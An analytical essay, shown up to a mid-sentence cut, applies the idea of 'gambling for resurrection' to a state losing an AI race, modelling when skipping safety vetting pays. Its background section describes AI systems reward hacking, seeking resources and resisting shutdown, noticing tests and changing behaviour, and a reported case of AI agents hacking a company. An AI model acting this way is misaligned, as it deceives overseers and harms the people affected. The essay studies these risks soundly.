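# Gambling for resurrection: why a state losing an AI race might accept the risk of catastrophe

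## What gambling for resurrection means, and how it applies to an AI race

Political scientists say that a leader gambles for resurrection when he is losing and takes a risk that is unlikely to pay off and bad for his country, because defeat would ruin him personally. For example, a president might be in the third year of a war that he began and is now losing. The enemy offers peace in exchange for one border province. His generals tell him privately that the terms will only get worse, and the country would do well to accept. But he expects parliament to remove him within days of the signing, and prosecutors to pursue him after that. So he orders a last offensive with the remaining reserves, though his own staff give it a slim chance. He would keep his office if it succeeded, but if it failed, the country would lose a second province and many thousands of lives, while he would lose only the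 office he was about to lose anyway.

A leader gambles for resurrection when he takes a long shot that is bad for his country on average because it is his best remaining chance of avoiding defeat and its consequences for him personally. A desperate move by a losing side does not always qualify. If the offensive had offered the country better prospects than the enemy's terms did, ordering it would have been sound strategy, however reckless it looked.

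### Where the term comes from

George Downs and David Rocke brought the phrase into the study of war with their 1994 paper, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. The paper analysed war as an agency problem, in which someone who decides for others knows more than they do and has different interests. Citizens cannot see what their leader knew when he chose to fight, so they judge him by how the war turns out. Dismissing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless leaders from entering them, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, even when a well-informed public would stop the war. Downs and Rocke returned to the subject in their 1995 book, *Optimal Imperfection?*, which some accounts give as the source of the term.

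Economists were using the phrase about failing banks before either work appeared. American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in savers' deposits and lent the money out for long terms, mostly as mortgages. When interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981, the market value of the industry's net worth vanished. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that 85 per cent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts had negative earnings in 1981. Regulators closed or merged only some of the worst cases and let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Federal insurance still protected depositors, so these thrifts could keep raising money, and their owners had a strong incentive to invest it in something risky. A 1989 Los Angeles Times article, *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed*, described the bet as "Heads they win; tails the taxpayers lose." If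 the investment paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners kept the gain. If it failed, the owners lost little or nothing, because the thrift was already insolvent, and the insurer (in the end, the taxpayer) covered the loss.

Romer and Weingast wrote their chapter for a conference in May 1990 and published it the following January, more than three years before Downs and Rocke's article. They put "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as an expression already in circulation, but credited nobody with it, so it is unclear who coined it. The idea was already widely known among banking economists. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, described the same conduct as "endgame gambles".

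To gamble for resurrection, the gambler has to stay in control after he has lost, a condition that is easier to see in banking than in war. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, described hundreds of "zombie" institutions that were economically dead but still open. In Ohio, Kane recounts, state examiners found in 1980 that a thrift called Home State Savings had lent far too much to a single securities firm. The losses were still small, and the examiners urged strong and immediate action. One superintendent after another put it off, and the thrift eventually lost about $145 million and failed in 1985. Kane argues that officials found it better for their own careers to hide an insolvency, or leave it to a successor, than to announce it. A wartime cabinet that expects to fall with its president has a similar reason to let him keep gambling.

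An incentive to gamble, in banking or elsewhere, is not enough to predict that someone will. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied financially distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. The banks generally became more careful. They slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and lowered the rates they paid depositors. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, although the regulations differed greatly. This finding is consistent with Kane's account, since some thrifts clearly did gamble even though troubled banks generally took less risk.

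### Diversionary war and preventive war

People often confuse gambling for resurrection with diversionary war, in which a leader starts a conflict abroad to distract the public from domestic trouble. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, which many observers read as General Galtieri's attempt to unite a discontented country behind its claim to the islands. Galtieri was in trouble at home, but he was not losing a war when he invaded. Some writers apply the term "gambling for resurrection" to such cases too, because the leader endangers his country to save himself. This wider usage fits an AI race poorly, because the leader of the losing state is gambling to beat a foreign rival.

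In a preventive war, by contrast, a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has the strength to do so. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traced such wars to promises that nobody can enforce. The rising state may offer peace, but nothing will hold it to the offer once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight now. Even a leader whose interests match the country's could follow this reasoning.

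The two courses would also involve different actions in an AI race. A preventive attack would target the rival's programme, through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres, whereas a state gambling for resurrection would leave that programme alone and use its own AI system before it was ready.

### The AI version

States in an AI race are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear driving the race, which is that whichever state gets there first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on its rivals. The paper has the United States and China in mind. The state that is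 ahead at a given moment is the leading state, and the other is the trailing state.

Using a new AI system early would be dangerous because it might pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and one central training method rewards whatever scores well on a measure that stands in for what they want. That measure can differ from what they actually want, and capable systems often find ways of scoring well that nobody intended. As evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the reports that OpenAI and the testing organisation METR published in August 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Many different aims can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may behave well for reasons that its developers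 cannot see and then act differently once it is in use.

Misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any aim, so a sufficiently capable misaligned system would have reason to seek both, and could harm people as a by-product. The worst outcome is a catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by an AI system that harms all sides, up to permanent loss of human control or extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a review the same year that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or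 that it poses none.

Vetting means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, and securing it, before anyone uses it. Testers might check whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people who give it instructions. Securing it includes guarding it against theft and limiting what it can access. Vetting does not guarantee safety. Rendall and colleagues note that today's most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour accordingly. An unvetted system may also turn out to work exactly as its makers hoped, which is why a losing leader can be tempted to use it.

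Vetting takes time, and the results may force the developers to restrict the system or retrain it. This creates the safety-performance trade-off, a choice between using a more capable version now at higher risk and using a safer version that is weaker or comes later. Rendall and colleagues assume this trade-off and write that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing safe AGI.

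With these pieces in place, the argument that a trailing state would gamble is a chain of four claims:

1. The state is behind in building advanced AI, and its leader knows it.
2. Losing the race would be very costly.
3. An unvetted system offers a real chance of catching up.
4. The leader knows that the system could cause a catastrophe, and he accepts the danger.

A state may not be able to tell whether it is losing an AI race. AI capability is harder to count than an opponent's tanks, and Rendall and colleagues describe the available assessments as imprecise and often inaccurate. A leader could therefore believe that he is behind when he is level, or the reverse. It is also unclear whether both sides are racing, and a state that isn't racing has no reason to gamble because it is behind. On Rendall and colleagues' reading, China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying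 to beat the United States to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to if the talk of a race takes hold.

Some politicians are convinced that winning the AI race will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The political scientist James Fearon is much less sure. He argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before long. If they are right, coming second would be uncomfortable but survivable, and a losing state would have much less reason to take a desperate gamble.

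The third claim depends on how large the gap is and how much of it the trailing state could close by skipping the checks. If the leading state is two years ahead and the checks take three months, skipping them will not by itself win the race.

The fourth claim matters most, and people who write about AI races tend to overlook it. A leader who does not believe in the danger is mistaken rather than gambling. Leaders could plausibly make this mistake. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, will be inclined to dismiss it as science fiction. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Such people might well cause a catastrophe, but they would not have knowingly accepted the risk of one.

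Stopping a mistaken leader may take a different approach from stopping a gambler. Good evidence of the danger might stop a mistaken leader, because it would correct his false belief. A gambler already has that evidence. Convincing him that the risk is larger than he thought may still deter him, but only if the risk then outweighs what he hopes to gain. Otherwise, somebody has to change what he stands to win or lose. Real leaders may fall between the two. Suppose a president puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, while his own scientists put it at one in five. If he would still go ahead at one in five, he is gambling; otherwise, he is mistaken. He may also prefer not to find out which estimate is right. When experts disagree this much, a leader who wants to use the system can usually find one who will give him a low estimate.

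A leader who knowingly accepts the danger may still not be gambling for resurrection in the strict sense, because he can have other reasons. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials facing defeat in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. "Some might take that gamble," they write. But the slogan expresses a judgement about the country's fate. A leader who sincerely believes that foreign domination would be nearly as bad as extinction might gamble on the country's behalf, with no thought for his own job. If he is right about the stakes, the country would have no complaint.

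Gambling for resurrection also requires that defeat be worse for the leader than for the people he governs. The parallel with the thrifts is weaker here, because a leader whose AI system escapes all control may die with everyone else. The thrifts' owners could walk away from a failed bet, and the president in the losing war risked little beyond an office he had already lost.

A third explanation is that people may take risks when they are losing that they would refuse when ahead, as a card player who is down for the evening raises the stakes. A president might therefore gamble even if he were certain of re-election and thought his country could live quite well in second place.

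## When a long shot pays for a state that is losing

In the simplest case, the trailing state acts as a single decision-maker who wants whatever is best for the country, and the leader's career and temperament play no part. The state can keep vetting its AI system and probably lose the race, or deploy it now, with a better chance of winning and a higher risk of catastrophe. Deploying now is sound strategy as long as the extra risk is small enough to be worth the better chance of winning. If a leader deploys when the risk is greater than that, he must have some other motive or have misjudged the risk, and gambling for resurrection becomes a possible explanation.

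### The decision rule

For the trailing state, the race can end in victory, defeat or catastrophe. We can score how bad the state considers each outcome, with victory at 0, catastrophe at 1 and defeat at e. If e is 0.3, the state thinks defeat is 30 per cent as bad as catastrophe, so it would be indifferent between losing for certain and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 70 per cent chance of winning. In race models, e is called enmity, a name that comes from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that enmity measures how a competitor compares a disaster with a rival's victory.

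Let w be the probability of winning and c the probability of catastrophe. A state that gets there first and then loses control of its system has suffered a catastrophe, so w counts only safe victories. Defeat has the remaining probability, 1 − w − c. To find the expected cost, multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add up:

expected cost = e(1 − w − c) + c = e(1 − w) + (1 − e)c

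The gamble raises both w and c. Each extra point of w saves the state e, because victory replaces defeat. Each extra point of c costs it only 1 − e, because the state would otherwise have suffered a defeat that cost e anyway. The gamble is therefore worth taking as long as

(1 − e) × added risk < e × gain in the chance of winning

If e is below 1, dividing both sides by 1 − e gives the limit:

acceptable added risk = gain in the chance of winning × e/(1 − e)

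Suppose rushing instead of finishing vetting raises the state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, from 5 to 25 per cent. At e = 0.3, the most added risk of catastrophe it would accept is 20 × 0.3/0.7, or about 8.6 points. If it finishes vetting, it loses the race 95 per cent of the time, and the expected harm is 0.285. If it rushes and accepts an 8.6 per cent risk of catastrophe, it loses the race about 66 per cent of the time, and the expected harm is again 0.285.

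The limit changes enormously with the cost of defeat:

| Cost of defeat (e) | Limit if the gamble gains 1 point | Limit if it gains 5 points | Limit if it gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 12% | 47% |

Two governments could agree on every technical fact about the system and still disagree about whether to use it, because their values of e differ. The gain of 20 points justifies accepting an almost even chance of catastrophe at e = 0.7, but only one chance in 500 at e = 0.01.

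### States near victory and states far behind

Under the rule, the risk a state should accept depends on how much the gamble raises its chance of winning. A state that goes from 50 to 70 per cent has the same limit as one that goes from 5 to 25. Being behind matters only because it leaves more room for improvement. If the rival's system poses no danger of its own, the highest risk a state should accept is e multiplied by its current chance of defeat, and only if the gamble rules out defeat altogether. At e = 0.3, that ceiling is 3 per cent for a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning and 28.5 per cent for a state with a 5 per cent chance.

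Rushing does little for a state that is hopelessly behind. If it lifts the state's chance of winning from zero to 1 per cent, then at e = 0.3 the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 0.4 per cent, and an unvetted system might well be more dangerous than that. The temptation is strongest for a state that expects to lose but is still close enough for rushing to raise its chance of winning substantially.

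Once e reaches 1, the formula no longer limits the risk a state should accept. If e is exactly 1, defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so the state should take any gamble that improves its chance of winning. If e is above 1, the state prefers catastrophe to defeat and would accept even a gamble that could not bring victory. That preference is the literal meaning of "Better dead than Red", and it is hard to believe that many governments would act on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, which puts e below 1. How far below is a matter of judgement, since defeat could mean anything from a weaker economy to foreign rule.

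### Danger from the rival's system

The rule counts only the risk that the gamble adds. The leading state's system might cause a catastrophe whatever the trailing state does. If that risk is 10 per cent and the gamble raises the total to 15 per cent, the trailing state should compare its limit with the increase of 5 percentage points rather than the total.

The total risk depends on whether the system that comes second is also used. Suppose that a vetted system carries a 10 per cent risk, whoever builds it, and the trailing state's unvetted system carries 30 per cent. If the first system to come into use ends the race, the trailing state adds danger only when it gets there first. If rushing puts it first in 30 per cent of cases, the total risk rises from 10 to 16 per cent. But a state that rushes and still comes second may put its unvetted system into use anyway. If both systems always come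 into use and fail independently, the total is 37 per cent. At e = 0.3, a gain of 20 points would justify the extra 6 points of risk but not the extra 27.

Race models usually assume the more favourable case. In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that the race stops when one side succeeds, so only the winner's safety matters. They acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own system.

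### A catastrophe would destroy the gambler too

The comparison with war and banking seems to fail here. The owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose, but a state that loses control of a superintelligent system could lose its whole population. Why would a state with no limit on its losses gamble as if someone else would cover them?

The rule already counts the state's own destruction in full. The strength of the objection depends on how much worse destruction would be than the defeat the state expects, a difference of 1 − e. If defeat means a permanent place behind a richer rival, the difference is huge and the objection is very strong. If the government expects conquest and the end of its way of life, the difference may be small, and the state is then in much the same position as the thrift's owners. The objection therefore shows that a large risk makes sense for the state as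 a whole only if e is high, but not that gambling is always irrational.

The physicist Arthur Compton said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity by setting the atmosphere alight in the first atomic test. His view implies a very low e. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him but do not rely on his view, because they doubt that states reason from humanity's point of view. They assume that a state cares above all about its own survival, and that being at an adversary's mercy is as bad for it as extinction, which makes e equal to 1 on the scale used here.

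They illustrate how such a state would reason. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. The United States goes ahead because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent chance. This conclusion depends on rating the two outcomes equally. If China were certain to keep its system under control, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.2e, compared with 0.1 from going ahead, so the United States should go ahead only if e is above 0.5, and at Compton's end of the scale it would stop.

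### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless argue that states which care only about survival should avoid the race. People favour racing because they believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

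The rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, especially if it feared for its nuclear deterrent. Secrecy would not easily solve this problem, because the rival could keep pace if its spies stole the work and would have more reason to use force if they couldn't. Losing control would also be more dangerous, since a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy the state that built it. To give one side a decisive lead, the system's abilities would probably have to grow very fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, who might use it to overthrow their own democracy.

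All of this makes the gamble less attractive under the decision rule. The risks of war and loss of control add to the expected harm of going ahead, and the danger to democracy means that the harm from victory is above 0. If that harm is 0.1 and the harm from defeat is 0.3, winning instead of losing avoids only 0.2, and the acceptable added risk for a 20-point gain in the chance of victory drops from 8.6 to 5.7 per cent. But the argument does not show that the actual risk exceeds any such limit. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that it is more likely if superintelligence really would be decisive.

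Their main conclusion is that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people instead think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma view and argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race.

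In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and one that holds back alone scores 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think that verification, meaning checks on whether each side is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. However, the numbers are invented, and the one-in-nine figure depends on how highly they rate mutual restraint.

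A trailing state should find a reliable agreement especially attractive. Suppose a mutual halt would give it a loss of 0.1, because it would remain somewhat weaker than its rival. At e = 0.3, a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of victory has an expected loss of 0.225 even with no risk of catastrophe, because the state still loses the race three times in four. That is more than 0.1, so the state should take the halt.

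The same reasoning explains why a low e can have opposite effects. If the rival is certain to keep racing, a low e discourages the gamble because defeat is tolerable. But if both sides have agreed to stop, a low e can make breaking the agreement more tempting, because a state that restarts the race and loses will suffer less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this second effect and predicts that it will matter most when the risk of catastrophe is low.

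A trailing state that is considering a gamble may not have the option of such an agreement, because it expects the leading state to keep racing and win. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, so Katzke and Futerman's argument gives the trailing state little reason to hold back.

### Tan's "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race already under way and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two equally matched states are each close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy incurs a cost and, if the system is safe, takes all or nearly all of the prize. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

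Suppose a state gains 100 from winning the prize and loses 10 by deploying, and each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The state that deploys first can expect 80 from the prize, minus 200 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment, which comes to −130. That is much worse than if nobody deployed. But if the rival deploys instead, the state gets no prize and still bears the risk of catastrophe, for an expected −200, so it does better by deploying first.

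If the cost of catastrophe doubles to 2,000, going first is worth −330 and waiting is worth −400, so going first is still better by 70. The state bears the cost of catastrophe either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. He calls the range in which each state prefers to deploy before its rival, even though it expects to lose by deploying, the "suicide region". With a catastrophe cost of 1,000, this region covers any prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling the cost to 2,000 raises the upper end to 512.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

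Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AI race he describes, waiting offers no protection, because the rival's system might kill everyone anyway. He concludes that an alarming accident short of a global disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the two sides stood to gain or lose.

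His result follows from the decision rule when the added risk is zero. If the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, deploying first adds no danger, so any gain in the chance of winning justifies it. This holds even if defeat isn't especially bad. In the first example, where the prize is worth 100 and catastrophe costs 1,000, the state still deploys, although defeat is only about 9 per cent as bad as catastrophe, measured from victory.

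A trailing state that skips vetting probably has a more dangerous system than the rival it hopes to beat. Suppose its system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 90 per cent chance, and that the state values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Going first is then worth −230 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. The trailing state should hold back, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to do so. Tan's cancellation effect therefore applies much better to two states with equally safe systems than to a state that skips vetting to catch up.

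Tan considers unequal systems from the viewpoint of a state that thinks its own is safer. Such a state has an extra reason to go first, which he calls the saviour premium and which grows with the severity of the catastrophe. He finds this attitude among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified racing partly by their own concern for safety. A trailing state could reason the same way if it distrusted its rival enough, and it might be right if the rival's vetting was poor. But a government looking for a reason to hurry has a strong incentive to judge the rival's engineers harshly.

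### What happens if one state holds back

Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman that a catastrophe would harm everyone, but they differ over what a state gains by waiting. Katzke and Futerman expect that if a state can show it is holding back, its rival will probably hold back too, which prevents the danger. Tan assumes that the rival will instead deploy an equally risky system immediately. His model allows safety research to make systems safer over time, but a state gains none of that time by waiting if its rival deploys at once. In a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, mutual restraint could be stable. Tan attributes this to timing, because the states in that model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing.

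Whether a race can stop once it has begun depends partly on what each side can see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose technology becomes more profitable and more dangerous as it advances, and they note that the model may also fit states such as the United States and China. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a certain point. Each is willing to stop because it knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's work as showing that racing can go on endlessly when risk is low but not when it is high. This is the opposite of Tan's result.

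That protection fails if firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. A firm that stops may then fall behind for a long time before its rival reacts, and the two can end up racing until disaster strikes. In one version of the model, the same thing happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break a slowdown.

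These results give only limited reassurance about a trailing state. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms start level, so neither has to accept permanent second place when it stops. The danger in the model also comes from how advanced the technology is, and neither firm can increase that danger by skipping tests.

Tan thinks better information could even provoke a gamble. A state can be careful if monitoring shows that its rival is far from success, but a trailing state that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in what Tan calls "self-defense". He argues this only in words, since the two sides in his equations are equally matched. The argument is plausible if defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe, or if the trailing state believes the rival's system is just as dangerous as its own. Otherwise, his equations imply that the trailing state has a reason to hold back.

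### Doubt about the size of the risk

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races creates a 15 per cent risk. They base this on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while typical estimates for human extinction were around 5 per cent. The surveys did not estimate how much risk one government would add by skipping its checks, so 15 per cent is best read as a reasonable assumption. Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is.

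Being unsure of the risk does not by itself make the gamble better or worse. The president puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, while his scientists put it at 20. If both figures are added risk and he gives them equal weight, the risk is 10.5 per cent. At e = 0.3, the limit for a gain of 20 points is 8.6 per cent, so the state should hold back. But a modest bias towards his own estimate is enough to change the decision. If he gives it a little more than 60 per cent of the weight, the average falls below the limit and the gamble seems worthwhile.

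Governments don't always do even this simple calculation. Alexander Müller quotes a US Department of War strategy memo that asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "imperfect alignment" refers to the danger of misaligned AI, the department has made the comparison that the decision rule describes, but the sentence includes no estimate of either risk.

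Disagreement about the risk also makes a gamble more likely. If each of two states independently has a one-in-five chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one will. Rendall and colleagues warn that the state that goes ahead may also win the race, because it has abandoned safety.

A careful state would estimate the gain and the risk together, because both depend on how powerful superintelligence turns out to be. The more powerful it is, the more being first is worth and the more dangerous it is to lose control. If it is as powerful as the advocates of racing believe, an accident could be fatal. A government that assumes enormous power when it estimates the value of winning, but treats the danger as an ordinary engineering problem, will find almost any gamble attractive.

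Doubt can also be a reason to test the system first. Suppose the president gives equal weight to the two estimates, and tests would show which is right but would halve the gain from 20 points to 10. At e = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.285 if the state refuses the gamble and about 0.299 if it gambles without tests. Testing, then going ahead only if the risk is 1 per cent, lowers it to about 0.274. At e = 0.7, the state would accept even a 20 per cent risk, so it would do better to skip the tests, which would halve the gain without changing its decision.

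## Why a leader may accept more risk than the country would

A country's leader gives the order to deploy an AI system, and defeat may be worse for him than for everyone else. On the scale where victory is 0 and catastrophe is 1, the country might put defeat at 0.3, while a president who expects to go to prison if he loses puts it at 0.7. Both could apply the decision rule correctly and still disagree about whether to use the same system. Political scientists have studied this gap between leaders and their countries mostly in the context of war.

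### Why citizens judge a leader by results

In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens can judge a leader only by results, because he knows more than they do about how a war is likely to go. Only he knows whether he is adventurous or timid. Citizens want to stop an adventurous leader from starting foolish wars and a timid one from avoiding wars worth fighting, but by judging results they also punish leaders who did nothing wrong.

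If 100 leaders begin wars with a 70 per cent chance of winning, and another 100 begin wars with a 20 per cent chance, about 110 will lose. If citizens dismiss every leader who loses, about 30 of those dismissed, or 27 per cent, will have made a reasonable decision and had bad luck. Downs and Rocke consider this harmful to the country, which loses capable leaders, as well as to the leaders themselves. But if citizens kept leaders who lost, an adventurous one could start a foolish war without risking his job.

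Dismissing leaders who lose wars backfires once a war is going badly, because the penalty is the same for a small defeat as for a large one. A leader with a 10 per cent chance of winning has a 10 per cent chance of keeping his office if he fights on, and none if he accepts the enemy's terms.

Citizens could promise to keep in office any leader who settles early. But a timid leader could then abandon a war he might have won and claim it was hopeless, and citizens would have no way to check.

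Citizens would probably know even less about an AI race. They can follow a war to some extent through casualty lists and lost towns, but a government may keep a new AI system's test results secret, and few voters could interpret them anyway. If a leader tries to catch up with a rival by deploying a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and, as is likely, none occurs, voters can't tell him apart from a leader who took a 1 per cent risk. If the system kills everyone, nobody is left to vote him out. When voters judge by results, the threat of being voted out therefore gives him an extra reason to avoid losing the race, but not to avoid extinction.

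### When a small defeat is as bad for the leader as a large one

Losing office is the only penalty in this account, but some leaders have much more to fear. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) distinguishes three fates for leaders after a war: staying in power, losing power, and losing power followed by exile, prison or death. Goemans developed the argument at greater length in *War and Punishment*, a book from the same year.

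Goemans argues that a leader's fate depends on the kind of regime he runs as well as on how badly he loses. A dictator who firmly controls the police can often stay in power after a moderate defeat. An elected leader may well lose office after one, but he usually keeps his life and freedom. The leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between these two, keep much of the population out of power but cannot suppress opposition completely. Goemans finds that only these leaders are likely to face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

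Suppose each leader scores 100 for keeping office, 60 for an ordinary retirement, and 0 for exile, prison or death. Each can accept a moderate defeat now or fight on, with a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 90 per cent chance of disaster. For simplicity, disaster brings the worst fate for all of them.

| Leader | Accepting a moderate defeat | Fighting on |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator who would stay in power | 100 | 10 |
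| Elected leader who would retire | 60 | 10 |
| Leader of a mixed regime who would go to prison | 0 | 10 |

The dictator and the elected leader both stop because they would lose something they still have in a larger defeat. The leader of the mixed regime has nothing left to lose, so even a 10 per cent chance is an improvement.

A leader is tempted to gamble because a larger defeat would not make his own position worse. Harsh punishment strengthens that temptation but isn't necessary for it. If the elected leader could retire comfortably even after a disaster, fighting on would be worth 64 to him, slightly more than the 60 he gets from settling. He too would then gamble, unless he cared at least a little about the extra lives lost.

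### Gambling when citizens know everything

In *Risky but Rational* (2008; published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2009), Goemans and Fey model a war in which everyone knows how the fighting is going, and find that a losing leader may still gamble. They doubt that giving citizens better information, the remedy Downs and Rocke's explanation seems to suggest, would be enough.

The leader in the model cares only about keeping office, and for that he needs the support of more than half of a group called the selectorate, the people whose backing keeps him in power. The better the war turns out, the more likely each member is to support him. If there are n members and each supports him with probability s, Goemans and Fey approximate his chance of staying in office as

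chance of staying in office = Φ[√n(s − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which traces an S-shaped curve. When s is well below one half, a slightly better result barely helps him. Near one half, the same improvement may save him, and well above it he is already safe.

If the selectorate has 200 members, and each member's probability of supporting the leader equals the share of the disputed territory he wins, a leader who settles for 40 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. If he instead orders an offensive that is equally likely to leave him with 20 or 60 per cent of the territory, the country still gets 40 per cent on average, but his chance of staying in office rises to 46 per cent. His chance is still 46 per cent if failure would leave only 10 per cent of the territory, even though the offensive is then worse for the country on average than the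 settlement.

A leader who is winning has the opposite incentive. If he can settle for 60 per cent, he has a 92 per cent chance of staying in office. An even bet between 40 and 80 per cent would cut that to about 54 per cent, so he turns it down. James Fearon has argued that leaders who welcome risk are rare, but Goemans and Fey reply that the same leader can be cautious while he is winning and take risks once he is losing, without any change in temperament.

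Citizens would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position. But after a bad result, they have no reason to keep the promise, and the leader knows this. If Goemans and Fey are right, publishing an AI system's test results would not necessarily stop a leader from deploying it, because he might still expect voters to remove him for losing the race.

The winning side can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering better terms. In the example, the losing leader would need about 49 per cent of the territory, instead of 40, to find settling as attractive as the offensive. But that would leave the winning leader with only 51 per cent and cut his chance of staying in office from 92 to about 54 per cent. In the model, the two sides settle if the outcome matters more to the winning leader's selectorate than to the loser's, and the losing side gambles if the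 reverse is true. Goemans and Fey believe this explains why Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 and why Britain did not offer terms that might have prevented it.

### Comparing the leader's limit with the country's

*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) distinguishes two reasons why a leader may refuse to make concessions. Defeat may make him more likely to lose office, and losing office may be dangerous for him. The less likely he is to lose office, or the less dangerous losing it would be, the more willing he is to accept a peaceful bargain.

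Both can go into the decision rule through the leader's own cost of defeat. Take a leader who thinks only of himself and considers his own execution as bad as a catastrophe. If he expects a 60 per cent chance of execution after losing the race, and a 40 per cent chance of an unhappy retirement that he scores at 0.25, his cost of defeat is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.7. A leader who is sure of a comfortable retirement might have a cost of only 0.1. If deploying the system early would raise the chance of winning by 20 points, their limits differ enormously:

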